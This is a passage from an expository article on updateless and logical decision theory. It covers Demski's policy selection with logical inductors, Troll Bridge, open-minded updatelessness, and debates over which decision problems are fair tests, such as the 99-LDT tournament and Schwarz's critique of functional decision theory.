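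A naive way to suppose "I dance if the money arrives" is to rule out the outcome where the money arrives and the agent doesn't dance. The probability of money is then 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and the policy is worth $400. For the policy of not dancing, the agent rules out the outcome where the money arrives and it dances. The probability of money falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and the policy is worth $167. The agent therefore decides to dance, as if refusing would make the money less likely.

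The remedy, which Demski credits to Garrabrant, is to treat "my code dances on seeing the money" as a fact about the code that can be true even if no money arrives. In this example, that fact is not correlated with the money, so the probability of money is 0.5 under each policy, and not dancing is better, at $500 versus $450. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, facts about the code are correlated with the money because the predictor has studied the code. Policy selection is similar, with the later prices as the observation. The remedy doesn't include a method for learning these correlations, but a policy-selecting agent can learn some of them from its random trials.

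### A digit, a prediction and a letter

In Omega's game with a digit of pi, let p be the probability of the rewarding parity according to the early market prices. A policy of paying is worth 10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100 dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the agent adopts the policy of paying whenever p is above 1/101. If the digit is too hard for the market to predict by day f(n), p is about one half and paying is worth about $4,950. Even if the market has settled on the losing parity by day n, the agent follows its policy and hands over $100.

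The early beliefs can therefore be quite bad without changing the choice, as long as they give the rewarding parity a probability above 1/101. But if the market has already ruled that parity out by day f(n), the agent refuses to pay. Demski points out that a slower-growing f would make the agent pay on easier digits too, but the agent would then have to take wilder possibilities seriously when it chooses its policy.

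*Agent Simulates Predictor* is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before choosing. In the original, proof-based version, the predictor has less computing power than the agent but stronger axioms. She can prove what the agent will do, and the agent can simulate her.

If the agent computes the prediction first and then takes the act with the highest payoff, it will take both boxes, because doing so yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the prediction is. The predictor can prove this, so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent unable to compute the prediction could have treated it as depending on its own choice, taken one box and received the million.

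In Demski's version, the agent and the predictor both use inductors and differ only in how long they run them. An inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger axioms, so the predictor no longer needs better axioms than the agent. She runs her inductor to day g(n), which comes before day n, and fills box B if the price of "the agent takes one box" is at least 95 cents. She may make mistakes at first, but if the agent settles on one choice, she will eventually predict it every time.

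Policy selection succeeds if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), because the predictor then has time to reproduce the agent's choice of policy. On day f(n) the agent doesn't know her prediction, but it can learn that she fills the box for agents with a one-boxing policy. It values a policy of taking both boxes at about $1,000 and a policy of taking one box at about $1,000,000, whatever the later prices show. It adopts the one-boxing policy, and the predictor works this out and fills the box. On day n the agent can calculate that the million is there, but it still leaves the other $1,000. If the agent had waited until after day g(n) to choose its policy, it could have computed the prediction first and would have taken both boxes.

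The 95% threshold lets the agent do slightly better than it would by always taking one box. If it takes one box with a probability just above 0.95, it gets the million every time and the extra $1,000 in almost 5% of cases, for an average of nearly $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to her confidence, an agent that takes one box with probability q can expect 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) dollars, so it should always take one box.

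Demski gives a related problem in which an agent's existence depends on its policy. A creator reads the agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. An agent that chooses its policy before working out whether it exists will plant, while one that already takes its existence for granted sees no reason to. Even with a small f(n), the agent may be able to infer that it exists before it chooses a policy if the inductor's starting axioms describe the agent or include what the agent senses.

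The blackmail problem with the share-trading agent and the possible scandal is called *XOR blackmail*. The name comes from "exclusive or" (XOR), because the researcher writes only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both.

To apply policy selection, Demski has to specify how the researcher learns what the agent would do with a letter she may never send. The researcher runs a simulated agent whose inductor has the letter among its starting facts, and observes its response. The real agent compares its policies before it considers any letter. A scandal is equally likely under both policies, and the only difference is that an agent with a policy of paying pays $100 million whenever there is no scandal. The agent therefore ignores the letter. If the letter arrives, the agent can infer that there is a scandal, but paying would not have prevented it.

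### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 5 for not crossing, and 0 if it crosses and a troll blows up the bridge. The troll does so only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an early form of the problem, in which an agent that crosses gets 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The post uses the example to show that B may follow logically from A even if B is not what would really happen if A were true.

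In the version for policy selection, the bad reason is a random trial. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses while choosing a policy at random. Random trials helped in the five-and-ten problem, but here they mislead the agent. Suppose it starts out believing that the bridge is dangerous. It then crosses only in random trials, and every crossing ends in an explosion, which seems to confirm the belief.

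Demski, who credits most of the ideas here to Sam Eisenstat, argues that even an agent that starts with the right belief will eventually stop crossing. The argument uses Löb's theorem, as the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem did. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0", and suppose n is large enough for the early prices to be roughly consistent with what the inductor has proved.

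1. Suppose the inductor has a proof of P by day f(n).
2. By its early prices, the agent then values crossing at 0 and not crossing at 5, so the best-rated policy is not to cross.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be in a random trial.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
5. So if the inductor has a proof of P by day f(n), P is true.
6. The agent can prove step 5 for itself, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P.
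7. Once f(n) is large enough for the inductor to have found this proof, the agent stops crossing except in random trials.

The agent now gets 5 in nearly every game, when it could have gotten 10. P is true, but only because the agent refuses to cross when crossing would be safe.

A slower-growing f doesn't solve the problem. In the game with digits of pi, later problems can use harder digits, so with a slow enough f the agent can always choose its policy before the market knows the digit. But a single proof about the bridge covers every sufficiently large n, so any f that keeps growing will eventually reach it. If f stopped growing early enough, the agent would avoid the proof, but it would have to keep choosing with the beliefs of one early day forever.

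Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment. Christiano asked about a trader who holds 90% of the market's initial wealth and strongly wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that if the price of a sentence jumps to $1 as soon as somebody proves it, this trader would lose everything once the inductor began proving that crossing was bad. He thought the result would probably also hold for inductors whose prices rise more gradually after a proof, but granted that the difference might block the proof about crossing. Even then, the agent would cross safely only because its prices lagged behind its proofs, and improving its reasoning could make its decisions worse.

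### Choosing when to choose

In the other problems, the agent has to choose its policy late enough to understand the problem but before it learns the facts it should ignore. Demski's results show only what the agent does in the long run, which takes longer to reach if f grows slowly. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent cannot use the prices of day 100 to choose a policy until n is about 10³⁰.

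An inductor's guarantees concern the long run, so its early prices may be poor. As Demski notes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), the agent could adopt a policy of waiting and choosing again later. But to see that waiting was worthwhile, it would have to know how poor its beliefs were, and its early prices may be wrong about that too. Ideally, the early beliefs would represent everything the agent might later calculate, so it could plan a sensible response to each result. Demski knew of no such beliefs for logical uncertainty.

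In a comment on the 2017 post, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could avoid the difficulty by looking for problems like Omega's at the very beginning and deciding at once how to handle them. Demski answered that the first prices would not be good enough for the agent to recognise such problems. He also doubted that information divides neatly into what to use and what to ignore. The agent has to decide how to respond to each piece of information, which is what a policy specifies.

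Richard Ngo suggested an extra stage, in which the prices of day f(f(n)) determine how to use those of day f(n), which determine how to use those of day n. If f is the base-2 logarithm and n is about 10³⁰, the first stage would fall around day 7. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning a harmful fact too soon, but also give more influence to the earliest and least sensible beliefs. Someone would still have to choose how fast f grows.

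Demski preferred to let human intuitions guide which facts an agent should ignore. He thought that an AI system could make serious mistakes by ignoring too much or too little. It could hand over control to beings that people don't think exist in the first case, and miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does in the second.

Policy selection also prevents the agent from reconsidering its policy within a problem. If the policy comes to prefer another program that runs about as quickly, Demski thinks it could use the later prices to predict what that program would do, and do the same, without replacing itself. This might be enough to make the agent consistent over time, although he has not proved it. He would rather have an agent that could keep reconsidering its policy and still be consistent, and he doubts that policy selection can provide one.

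### Why an agent can't have everything

Soto, who had worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argued in 2024 that nobody will find a perfect choice of f, because the benefits of learning a fact conflict with the benefits of not updating on it. An agent that learns a digit of pi can use it wherever the true digit matters, but if it lets the digit affect its choices, it loses the gains that depend on how it would have acted if the digit had been different. For each fact, the agent has to decide whether its later choices should depend on that fact.

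Soto argues that letting the agent learn everything and then decide what to use only moves the problem to the rule for deciding. If the rule depends on everything the agent has learned, the agent has already updated. If it doesn't, the agent must have fixed the rule in advance and may have chosen it badly.

The two benefits don't conflict in a game the agent foresees. Suppose it expects either a quiz question about a digit's parity or a visit from Omega. It can plan to calculate the digit and answer correctly in the quiz, and to pay Omega regardless of the digit. In situations it has not foreseen, it would have to either happen to start with a good prior or think at length about which facts to ignore, and it would learn some of those facts in the process.

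Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no need to stay ignorant, since it responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that the agent may plan to use what it learns, but argued that it has to make that plan using its prior, and that agents with different priors will make different plans, some of them bad. This is a strong argument against a universal rule for choosing f, but it doesn't show that an agent must do badly in the problems it is likely to face.

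As with the auxiliary bit, an agent can sometimes work out what to ignore by looking at how Omega makes its prediction. *Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski and two colleagues, describes a game in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. The coin is biased, every bias is equally likely beforehand, and the agent sees some practice tosses first.

If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those same practice tosses, the agent should use them. If h is the agent's probability of heads, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11. It should therefore pay after eight heads in eight practice tosses, when h is 9/10, but refuse after ten heads in ten, when h is 11/12.

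Suppose Omega instead pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over every set of practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay no matter what the practice tosses show. Tails has a probability of one half before any tosses, so if a set of practice tosses has probability p, deciding to pay after seeing it adds $50p to the expected reward and at most $10p to the expected cost. In both versions, the agent should use the practice tosses only if Omega does.

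Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its calculations in the same way, and to act as if it had updated on them unless it has a good reason not to. This would limit the damage that poor early beliefs could do. But a calculation changes many of an inductor's prices at once, so it isn't obvious what the agent has "observed". They propose to treat the full list of prices as the observation. On any given day, though, a sentence stating all the prices is much longer than any sentence on the market, so the inductor has no probability for it. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its probabilities to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and some further conditions would be enough, but they have no proof.

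### Letting the prior give way

Soto uses the term *partial updatelessness* for theories that update on some kinds of information but not others. These theories can't all be ranked from less to more updateless. For example, one agent might update on coin tosses but not on digits of pi, while another does the reverse, and neither would be more updateless than the other.

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski argues for *open-minded updatelessness*, in which the agent can revise the prior it uses to choose policies. He begins with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. If each dollar is always worth the same to the agent, an updateless agent pays every week forever. Demski expects many readers who would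 pay the first few times to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

Suppose an agent initially thinks it is equally likely to be on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. If the reward is more than the $4,950 that paying Omega is worth, the updateless agent refuses Omega, even after years of living on Earth. Even if the agent initially gives Lizard World only one chance in a million, a reward of $5 billion is enough. Agents that have to learn about the world need priors that cover many possibilities, and such priors will include many strange worlds like this one.

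Demski's condition of *Eventual Learning* would prevent this. The agent chooses its policy by a prior that it has updated on its early observations but not on its recent ones, and it must eventually update on every observation. For example, an agent might always ignore what it has learned in the last 52 weeks. If Omega kept using the same coin, this agent would pay 52 times, losing $5,200, and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because each new result would be too recent to count. Demski uses the condition to show that an updateless agent may fail to learn which problem it faces, although the usual arguments for updatelessness assume that it knows. He doesn't insist that every rational agent must satisfy the condition.

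He also explores a suggestion from Garrabrant and another researcher to treat the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will visit five times and the agent starts with $500. The two parties are the agent in the world where it won the toss and the agent in the world where it lost. A common bargaining rule is to maximise the product of what the two parties end up with.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth if it won the toss | Wealth if it lost the toss | Product |
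|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

By this rule, the agent should pay twice and then refuse. An agent that maximised expected dollars would pay all five times. The bargain fits the intuition that one payment may be reasonable and an endless series is not. But, as Demski acknowledges, the losing side gets nothing in return for its payments, so it has no reason to agree to them unless they are part of a larger bargain.

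A defender of the original theory can object that an agent with a changing prior is inconsistent over time and would want to rewrite itself as fully updateless. In 2024, Demski replied that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either. *Understanding Trust* has since proved this for UDT1.1, assuming that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. This weakens his reply for agents that are uncertain only about events, but there is still no such proof for agents that are uncertain about mathematics.

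Demski's other reply is about where the prior comes from. Suppose people could build an updateless AI system with exactly their values and only had to give it a prior. The defender would give it the human prior, but nobody knows exactly what that is. If the designers had narrowed it down to two candidates, and using the wrong one would be disastrous, they would want the system to find out which was right and update on the answer. Demski argues that people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they should use. This is a good reason to let an agent correct its prior, but it doesn't determine which discoveries should count as corrections and which only show that the agent has lost a bet.

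A commenter on Soto's post proposed one possible boundary, between the agent's own calculations and its observations of the world. In his 2019 post, Demski still thought that agents should be updateless about physical events. He no longer thought this made sense for logical facts, though he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently. In a December 2025 reply to his 2024 post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, took the firmer position that an agent should keep to its prior about physics but learn about logic from experience. She compares the conflict between a fixed prior and learning to the problem of irreversible mistakes, where an agent that relies on its prior to avoid traps can't also explore every opportunity. She believes that her formal criterion for such agents implies something like Eventual Learning, but she hasn't proved it yet.

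Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between logical and physical information. In Hebbar's calculator example, drawing such a line means that an agent that reads a digit of pi from the display may pay Omega, while an agent that works out the same digit in its head refuses.

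## Which problems are a fair test

Supporters of updateless decision theory argue for it largely from results. Their agent gets the million in Newcomb's problem and the ride out of the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker, while a causal agent usually gets neither. They make the same argument for *logical decision theory* (LDT), the family of theories in which an agent chooses its algorithm's output. This family includes updateless, timeless and functional decision theory.

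The argument needs some limit on which problems count, because anyone can invent a problem that penalises agents for following a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to an agent only if it follows evidential decision theory. They grant that no theory outperforms all others in every setting, and claim only that functional decision theory seems to match or beat its rivals in fair problems. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an online defence, argues that functional decision theory beats or ties causal decision theory at nearly every level of idealisation, from totally abstract to totally practical.

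The strongest version of the claim has two parts. The first is that in every fair problem, an LDT agent does at least as well as any other agent would in its place. The second is that every problem that is fair to causal decision theory is also fair to LDT, as are others such as Newcomb's, so an agent loses nothing by switching to LDT.

### From acts to policies

According to Arbital's *Fair problem class*, a problem is fair if an agent's payoff depends only on its choices and policies, and not directly on its algorithm. Paying $10 to anyone who chooses X and nothing to anyone who chooses Y is fair. It would be unfair to pay the $10 only to an "alphabetizing" agent, which chooses X because X comes before Y in the alphabet, and nothing to an agent that chooses X because it wants money.

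In his 2010 paper on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky sorted fair problems by what their payoffs may depend on. In an *action-determined* problem, the payoff depends only on acts the agent has already performed. In a *decision-determined* problem, it may also depend on the sort of choice the agent makes at another point in the problem. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because the predictor fills box B according to the choice the agent will make later.

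Counterfactual mugging requires a wider class of fair problems. If the coin lands tails, Omega pays according to how the agent would have answered a request that Omega never makes. Yudkowsky's 2010 definition excludes this because it covers only decisions that the agent definitely faces, but Arbital's definition allows it because it mentions policies.

| What the payoff may depend on | Example | Theory that fits |
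|---|---|---|
| Acts the agent has performed | Two buttons that pay different sums | Causal |
| The above, plus predictions of choices the agent will face | Newcomb's problem | Timeless |
| The above, plus what the agent would do in situations that never arise | Counterfactual mugging | Updateless |

Each class contains the one above it. A rule that refers to "the act the agent performed" can be reworded to refer to "the sort of choice the agent makes" without changing anyone's payoff.

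Yudkowsky uses an imaginary agent called Gloria to show that an agent can do best in every decision-determined problem. Such a problem has a table that gives the expected payoff for each sort of choice, and the table is the same for every agent. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the table gives $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Gloria knows the table and makes the choice with the highest expected payoff. Every other agent's expected payoff also comes from the table, so none can have a higher one than Gloria.

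The proof is short largely because the definition assumes that all agents share one table and that Gloria knows what is in it. An actual decision theory needs a way to derive the table from a description of the problem, which involves logical counterfactuals.

Past results can't establish that agents share a table. In Yudkowsky's example, everyone who has chosen vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has chosen vaccine B was ill for a month. People with a certain gene would have been ill for only a day with B, but none of them ever tried it. The results so far depend only on the choice, yet people with the gene should choose differently from everyone else. Yudkowsky therefore requires that the rules of the problem mention nothing about the agent except its choices.

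The rules may still involve chance, so the predictor can make mistakes, but she must be equally reliable whatever algorithm the agent uses. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem was not strictly fair, because the predictor left box B empty for anyone she expected to decide by tossing a coin.

The causal theorists Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded from Newcomb's problem that a predictor who richly rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. Yudkowsky replies by imagining a predictor who really is biased and leaves box B empty for followers of some theory Q, whatever they would choose. Q's followers can't change this, so they may as well take both boxes. But in Newcomb's problem, anyone who predictably takes only box B can expect the million, regardless of their reasons.

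Real situations rarely meet Yudkowsky's standard exactly. In the hitchhiker problem, some people blush more readily than others, and some wrongly believe that they will pay. Yudkowsky calls such cases "decision-contaminated", and argues that if a driver can read a passenger's intentions even slightly, the causal calculation is slightly wrong. If the driver relied only on the passenger's reputation, a causal agent would do well, because its past acts cause its reputation. Drivers probably learn something from a passenger's face, but how much this matters in practice is an empirical question.

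### One causal agent among ninety-nine

Dai proposed a counterexample in which the causal agent comes out ahead. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes it as a tournament of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas played by 99 LDT agents and one causal agent. No player can tell which kind of opponent it has.

Suppose each player meets every other player once. The payoffs are the same as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. The causal agent defects in every game because it treats its opponents' choices as fixed. An LDT agent reasons that the other 98 LDT agents will choose as it does, so it compares the two rows below and cooperates.

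| What the LDT agents do | Score of each LDT agent | Score of the causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 98 × 2 + 0 = 196 | 99 × 3 = 297 |
| Defect | 98 × 1 + 1 = 99 | 99 × 1 = 99 |

The causal agent finishes 101 points ahead of everybody else. This result depends on the players being anonymous. If the LDT agents could recognise one another, they would cooperate among themselves and defect against the causal agent. Each LDT agent would then score 197, and the causal agent would score 99.

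One reader of Yudkowsky's page could not see how the LDT agents were losing, since they score about twice what they would get by defecting. They are making the best choice open to them as a group. If all 100 players were causal agents, everyone would score 99. But if a causal agent replaced just one LDT agent, the remaining 98 would still cooperate, and the newcomer would score 98 × 3 + 1 = 295, where the LDT agent scored 196. So an LDT agent does not do best in the tournament, if doing best means that no other agent would score more in its place.

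The causal agents keep their advantage until they make up half of the players. With k causal agents among the 100, an LDT agent scores 2(99 − k) if all the LDT agents cooperate and 99 if they all defect, so cooperating gives them a higher score up to k = 49. With 50 causal agents, the LDT agents defect as well and everyone scores 99. If the winners of such tournaments had more offspring, causal agents would spread until the LDT agents stopped cooperating.

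Dai had raised the difficulty in 2009 with a smaller game, in which a designer submits a program to play alongside two timeless agents. The organiser shows the timeless agents the new program's code, then draws two of the three players at random for a single Prisoner's Dilemma without telling them who they are facing. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0.

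If the designer submits a causal agent, each timeless agent that plays is equally likely to face it or the other timeless agent. Cooperating gives a timeless agent an expected payoff of 2.5 and defecting gives it 1, so the timeless agents cooperate. The causal agent then gets 6 when it plays, while a timeless agent in its place would have gotten 5. So the designer should submit a causal agent, even if the designer follows timeless decision theory. This counts against the idea that timeless agents never have a reason to replace themselves with another kind of agent.

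In reply, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the timeless agents defected whenever someone submitted a causal agent, to discourage designers from submitting them. Another participant answered that causal agents might arise by random mutation, which nobody can discourage. Dai still counted the problem as unsolved in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a later post listing questions the theory had raised.

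### The same act with different consequences

In the first of his two replies to the tournament, Yudkowsky imagined adding an agent called LDT-Prime, whose algorithm differs just enough from the others' that it doesn't see its choice as linked to theirs. It defects, scores as well as the causal agent, and still does better than a causal agent in Newcomb's problem. So the causal agent's advantage in the tournament doesn't come from anything specific to causal decision theory.

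The reply is a better defense of logical reasoning in general than of the original LDT agents, because LDT-Prime beats those agents too. LDT-Prime also does well only while it is rare. If 99 copies of it entered the tournament, they would all make the same choices and face the original problem.

Yudkowsky's other reply is that the tournament is unfair. In his example, a $20 bill lies in the street, and two days earlier Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up the bill. An LDT agent leaves the money. A causal agent takes it, remarks that Omega has already gone, and chides the LDT agent for passing up $20 that anyone could have taken. The causal agent believes that both faced the same problem. The LDT agent believes that the problems differed, because the bombing depended on its own algorithm's output and not on the causal agent's.

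The two agents use different meanings of "fair". On a *causal reading*, a problem is fair if the same act would earn any agent the same payoff, with everything the act doesn't cause held fixed. On a *logical reading*, a problem is fair if the same act has the same logical consequences for every agent, including those for copies and predictors.

Removing a small asymmetry makes it easier to apply both readings to the tournament. In Dai's version, the causal agent meets 99 LDT agents, but each LDT agent meets only 98 other LDT agents and the causal agent. Yudkowsky therefore compares two possible entrants to the same contest, who would each play the same 98 LDT agents.

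| Entrant's choice | Score of a causal entrant | Score of an LDT entrant, others held fixed | Score of an LDT entrant, others changing with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| Defect | 294 | 294 | 98 |

On the causal reading, the tournament is fair because the second and third columns match. The claim that LDT agents do best in every fair problem is then false, because the causal entrant scores 294 by defecting while the LDT entrant scores 196 by cooperating. The logical reading compares the second and last columns instead. Defecting gives a causal entrant 294 and an LDT entrant 98, so the tournament is unfair and is not a counterexample to the claim.

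The logical reading does not establish the other part of the claim, that LDT's fair class contains all of causal decision theory's. Causal theorists still regard the tournament as fair, and their agent handles it perfectly, but LDT's supporters have to exclude it from their own fair class. They can restore the containment only by applying the logical reading to causal decision theory's problems as well, which a causal theorist has no reason to accept. Yudkowsky conceded that the orphanage example alone seems enough to "technically refute" the statement that LDT's fair class is strictly larger. He added that the tournament, unlike the orphanage, seems in some sense natural or realistic.

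A good argument for the logical reading is that an LDT entrant cannot defect while the other players cooperate, because its own algorithm determines what they do. Holding their choices fixed credits it with 294 points that it could never score. Newcomb's problem passes the same test, since the predictor's forecast tracks any agent's choice, whether or not the agent follows causal decision theory.

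However, the rules of the tournament don't refer to the entrant's algorithm. The 98 opponents would play the same way whoever entered, and nobody has singled out LDT agents for punishment. The contest looks fair by the wording of Yudkowsky's 2010 definition, which bars only rules that refer to something about the agent other than its choices. Deciding that it is unfair requires an account of which facts depend on which algorithms, and LDT does not yet have a general one.

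Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar gap in a footnote about Fiona, their name for an agent that follows functional decision theory. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but Fiona always loses, while agents that follow other theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, an agent that follows causal decision theory, in a different game where anyone who acts like a copy of Carl is punished. They don't know how to find such a counterpart for every problem, and sometimes there may not be one.

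### Whether Agent Simulates Predictor is fair

LDT's defenders want to exclude the tournament because of the other players. Some defenders also want to exclude Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction before choosing.

In an online discussion of what makes a problem fair, the person who raised the question argued that this problem depends on the agent's algorithm, because the predictor can reliably forecast only agents whose algorithms are simple enough for her to predict. If two agents both take one box but she foresees this for only one of them, that agent earns $1,000,000 and the other earns nothing. This breaks Yudkowsky's condition that the predictor be equally reliable for all algorithms.

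Another participant had defined several classes of fair problems for updateless agents, including one made up of programs with access to a halting oracle. Agent Simulates Predictor did not translate into any of these classes, and the participant agreed that the problem seemed unfair in spirit. No one in the discussion offered a satisfactory class of ordinary programs with limited computing power.

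Dai objected to excluding Agent Simulates Predictor. He thought an agent could probably solve it without doing worse elsewhere, so a definition of fairness that left it out would only be an excuse for not solving it. He preferred to call a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. Agent Simulates Predictor captures an aspect of bargaining, where an agent that can predict its opponent may end up with the smaller share.

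The questioner suspected that doing well on problems of this kind would mean doing badly on others. Dai replied that an agent could combine two theories, one that does well only on problems of this kind and one that does well only on the rest. The agent would first work out which kind of problem it faces and then apply the theory that suits it. This procedure is itself a decision theory, and it does well on both kinds.

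The argument assumes that the agent can identify the problem without hurting its chances. That assumption is risky here, because the agent loses the million if it calculates the prediction too early. But Demski's policy selection avoids this risk when the predictor has enough time to reproduce the agent's choice of policy. This supports Dai's view that the problem is solvable.

Another argument that the problem is fair is that the agent's algorithm matters less if the game is repeated many times. A predictor who learns from the agent's earlier choices might misjudge an unfamiliar algorithm at first, but an agent that always takes one box will eventually convince her, whatever its code. If this took 20 rounds, the agent would lose $20 million but would still average $998,000 a round over 10,000 rounds. In the long run, only the agent's policy affects its average. The fairness of a single round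 against a predictor with no record to learn from remains as doubtful as before.

Dai also suggested that researchers look for the theory that performs best on the problems people and AI systems will probably meet, instead of defining fair classes. The questioner replied that defining fair classes had been useful for theory, since one such class had led to causal decision theory and another to timeless decision theory. These aims are compatible, but a proof that an agent does best in some class gives little information about how often the agent will meet problems from that class.

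### Whether the richer agent is more rational

Some critics accept that LDT agents often end up richer but deny that this makes them rational. The causal theorist James Joyce wrote a dialogue between Rachel, who takes the thousand dollars in a version of Newcomb's problem, and Irene, who refuses it and gets rich. Rachel admits she would like to be the type who refuses, but explains that this means she wishes she had Irene's options, not that she endorses Irene's choice.

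Yudkowsky answers that Rachel wishes only to be someone who refuses the thousand, not to have Irene's genes or any particular way of thinking, and that refusing is one of her options. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer and a two-boxer continue the debate. The one-boxer counts long-run riches as evidence of rationality, provided that each person repeatedly faces the same choice and always chooses the same way. The two-boxer objects that this unfairly compares people who had different opportunities.

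A blackmail problem from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how much depends on the comparison. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000, and the program automatically sends the agent a letter. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she is always right about agents that would pay, but wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those that would refuse. For 10,000 agents of each kind, the results on average are:

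| | Agents blackmailed | Total loss | Loss per blackmailed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that pay | 10,000 | $10 million | $1,000 |
| Agents that refuse | 9 | $9 million | $1,000,000 |

A functional agent refuses to pay because its expected loss is $900 if it refuses and $1,000 if it pays. It would pay if the blackmailer's error rate were above 0.1%. Refusing is slightly better if we compare total losses, but a thousand times worse if we compare only the losses of agents who get a letter.

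Schwarz prefers the second standard. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. He thinks refusing would be insane. People who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, but this person is already being blackmailed. Similarly, anyone who can see into both of Newcomb's boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both, whatever they see. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts.

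One of Schwarz's readers replied that situations in which causal agents do better are much rarer than those in which functional agents do. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population. He thought it somewhat better to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose, but said he could not prove this either.

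Another reader passed on a reply from LessWrong, which was that the person reading the letter might be a hypothetical version of the agent, whose response the blackmailer is working out before she decides whether to act. If that version refuses, the real agent never gets a letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that he saw no argument that hypothetical versions of him should affect what he ought to do. The LessWrong reply is strongest when the blackmailer never errs, because then no real refuser gets a letter, whereas nine do in the example above.

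Schwarz also gives a case in which functional agents seem to lead worse lives. A person knows that having children would make them miserable, but they would rather be miserable than not exist. They also have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended having no children, they would probably never have been born, so a functional agent has children and is miserable. A causal agent with the same father has no children and is happier.

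This case resembles the tournament in that the causal child benefits from a father who followed functional decision theory, just as the causal player benefits from opponents who cooperate. The case is fair on the causal reading but unfair on the logical one, because not having children has different logical consequences for the two children. A defender who rejects the tournament as unfair can also reject this case, but must explain why so many unfair cases resemble ordinary situations.

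Schwarz suggests that someone building an agent should change what it cares about and leave its decision theory alone. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who both confess get five years each, and two who both stay silent get one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose a causal agent faces her clone and cares as much about the clone's sentence as about her own, so she adds the two together. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so she can stay silent. Similarly, an agent too proud to submit, even to avoid ruin, is a poor target for blackmail.

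An agent like this would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz thinks practically never arises. His proposal is attractive for a designer who can choose the agent's preferences, but it doesn't help an agent that already has selfish preferences and wants to know how to satisfy them, which is the question decision theories are meant to answer.

Schwarz's criticism of the fairness claim itself is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, and Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means that behaviour is evidence of the outcome, evidential agents will often do better. If it means what would happen if the agent acted differently, causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't control. Defenders of functional decision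 theory get the result they want only on a reading that Schwarz considers tailored to the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal criterion of fairness and would like one.

In 2010 Yudkowsky argued that a causal agent that cares only about outcomes, and expects to face decision-determined problems, would choose to become like Gloria if it could. This avoids part of the dispute because it doesn't call causal agents irrational or require agreement on what rationality is. But the same test is a problem for LDT in Dai's three-player game, where a designer who follows timeless decision theory would rather submit a causal agent.

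## Why no agent does best in every problem

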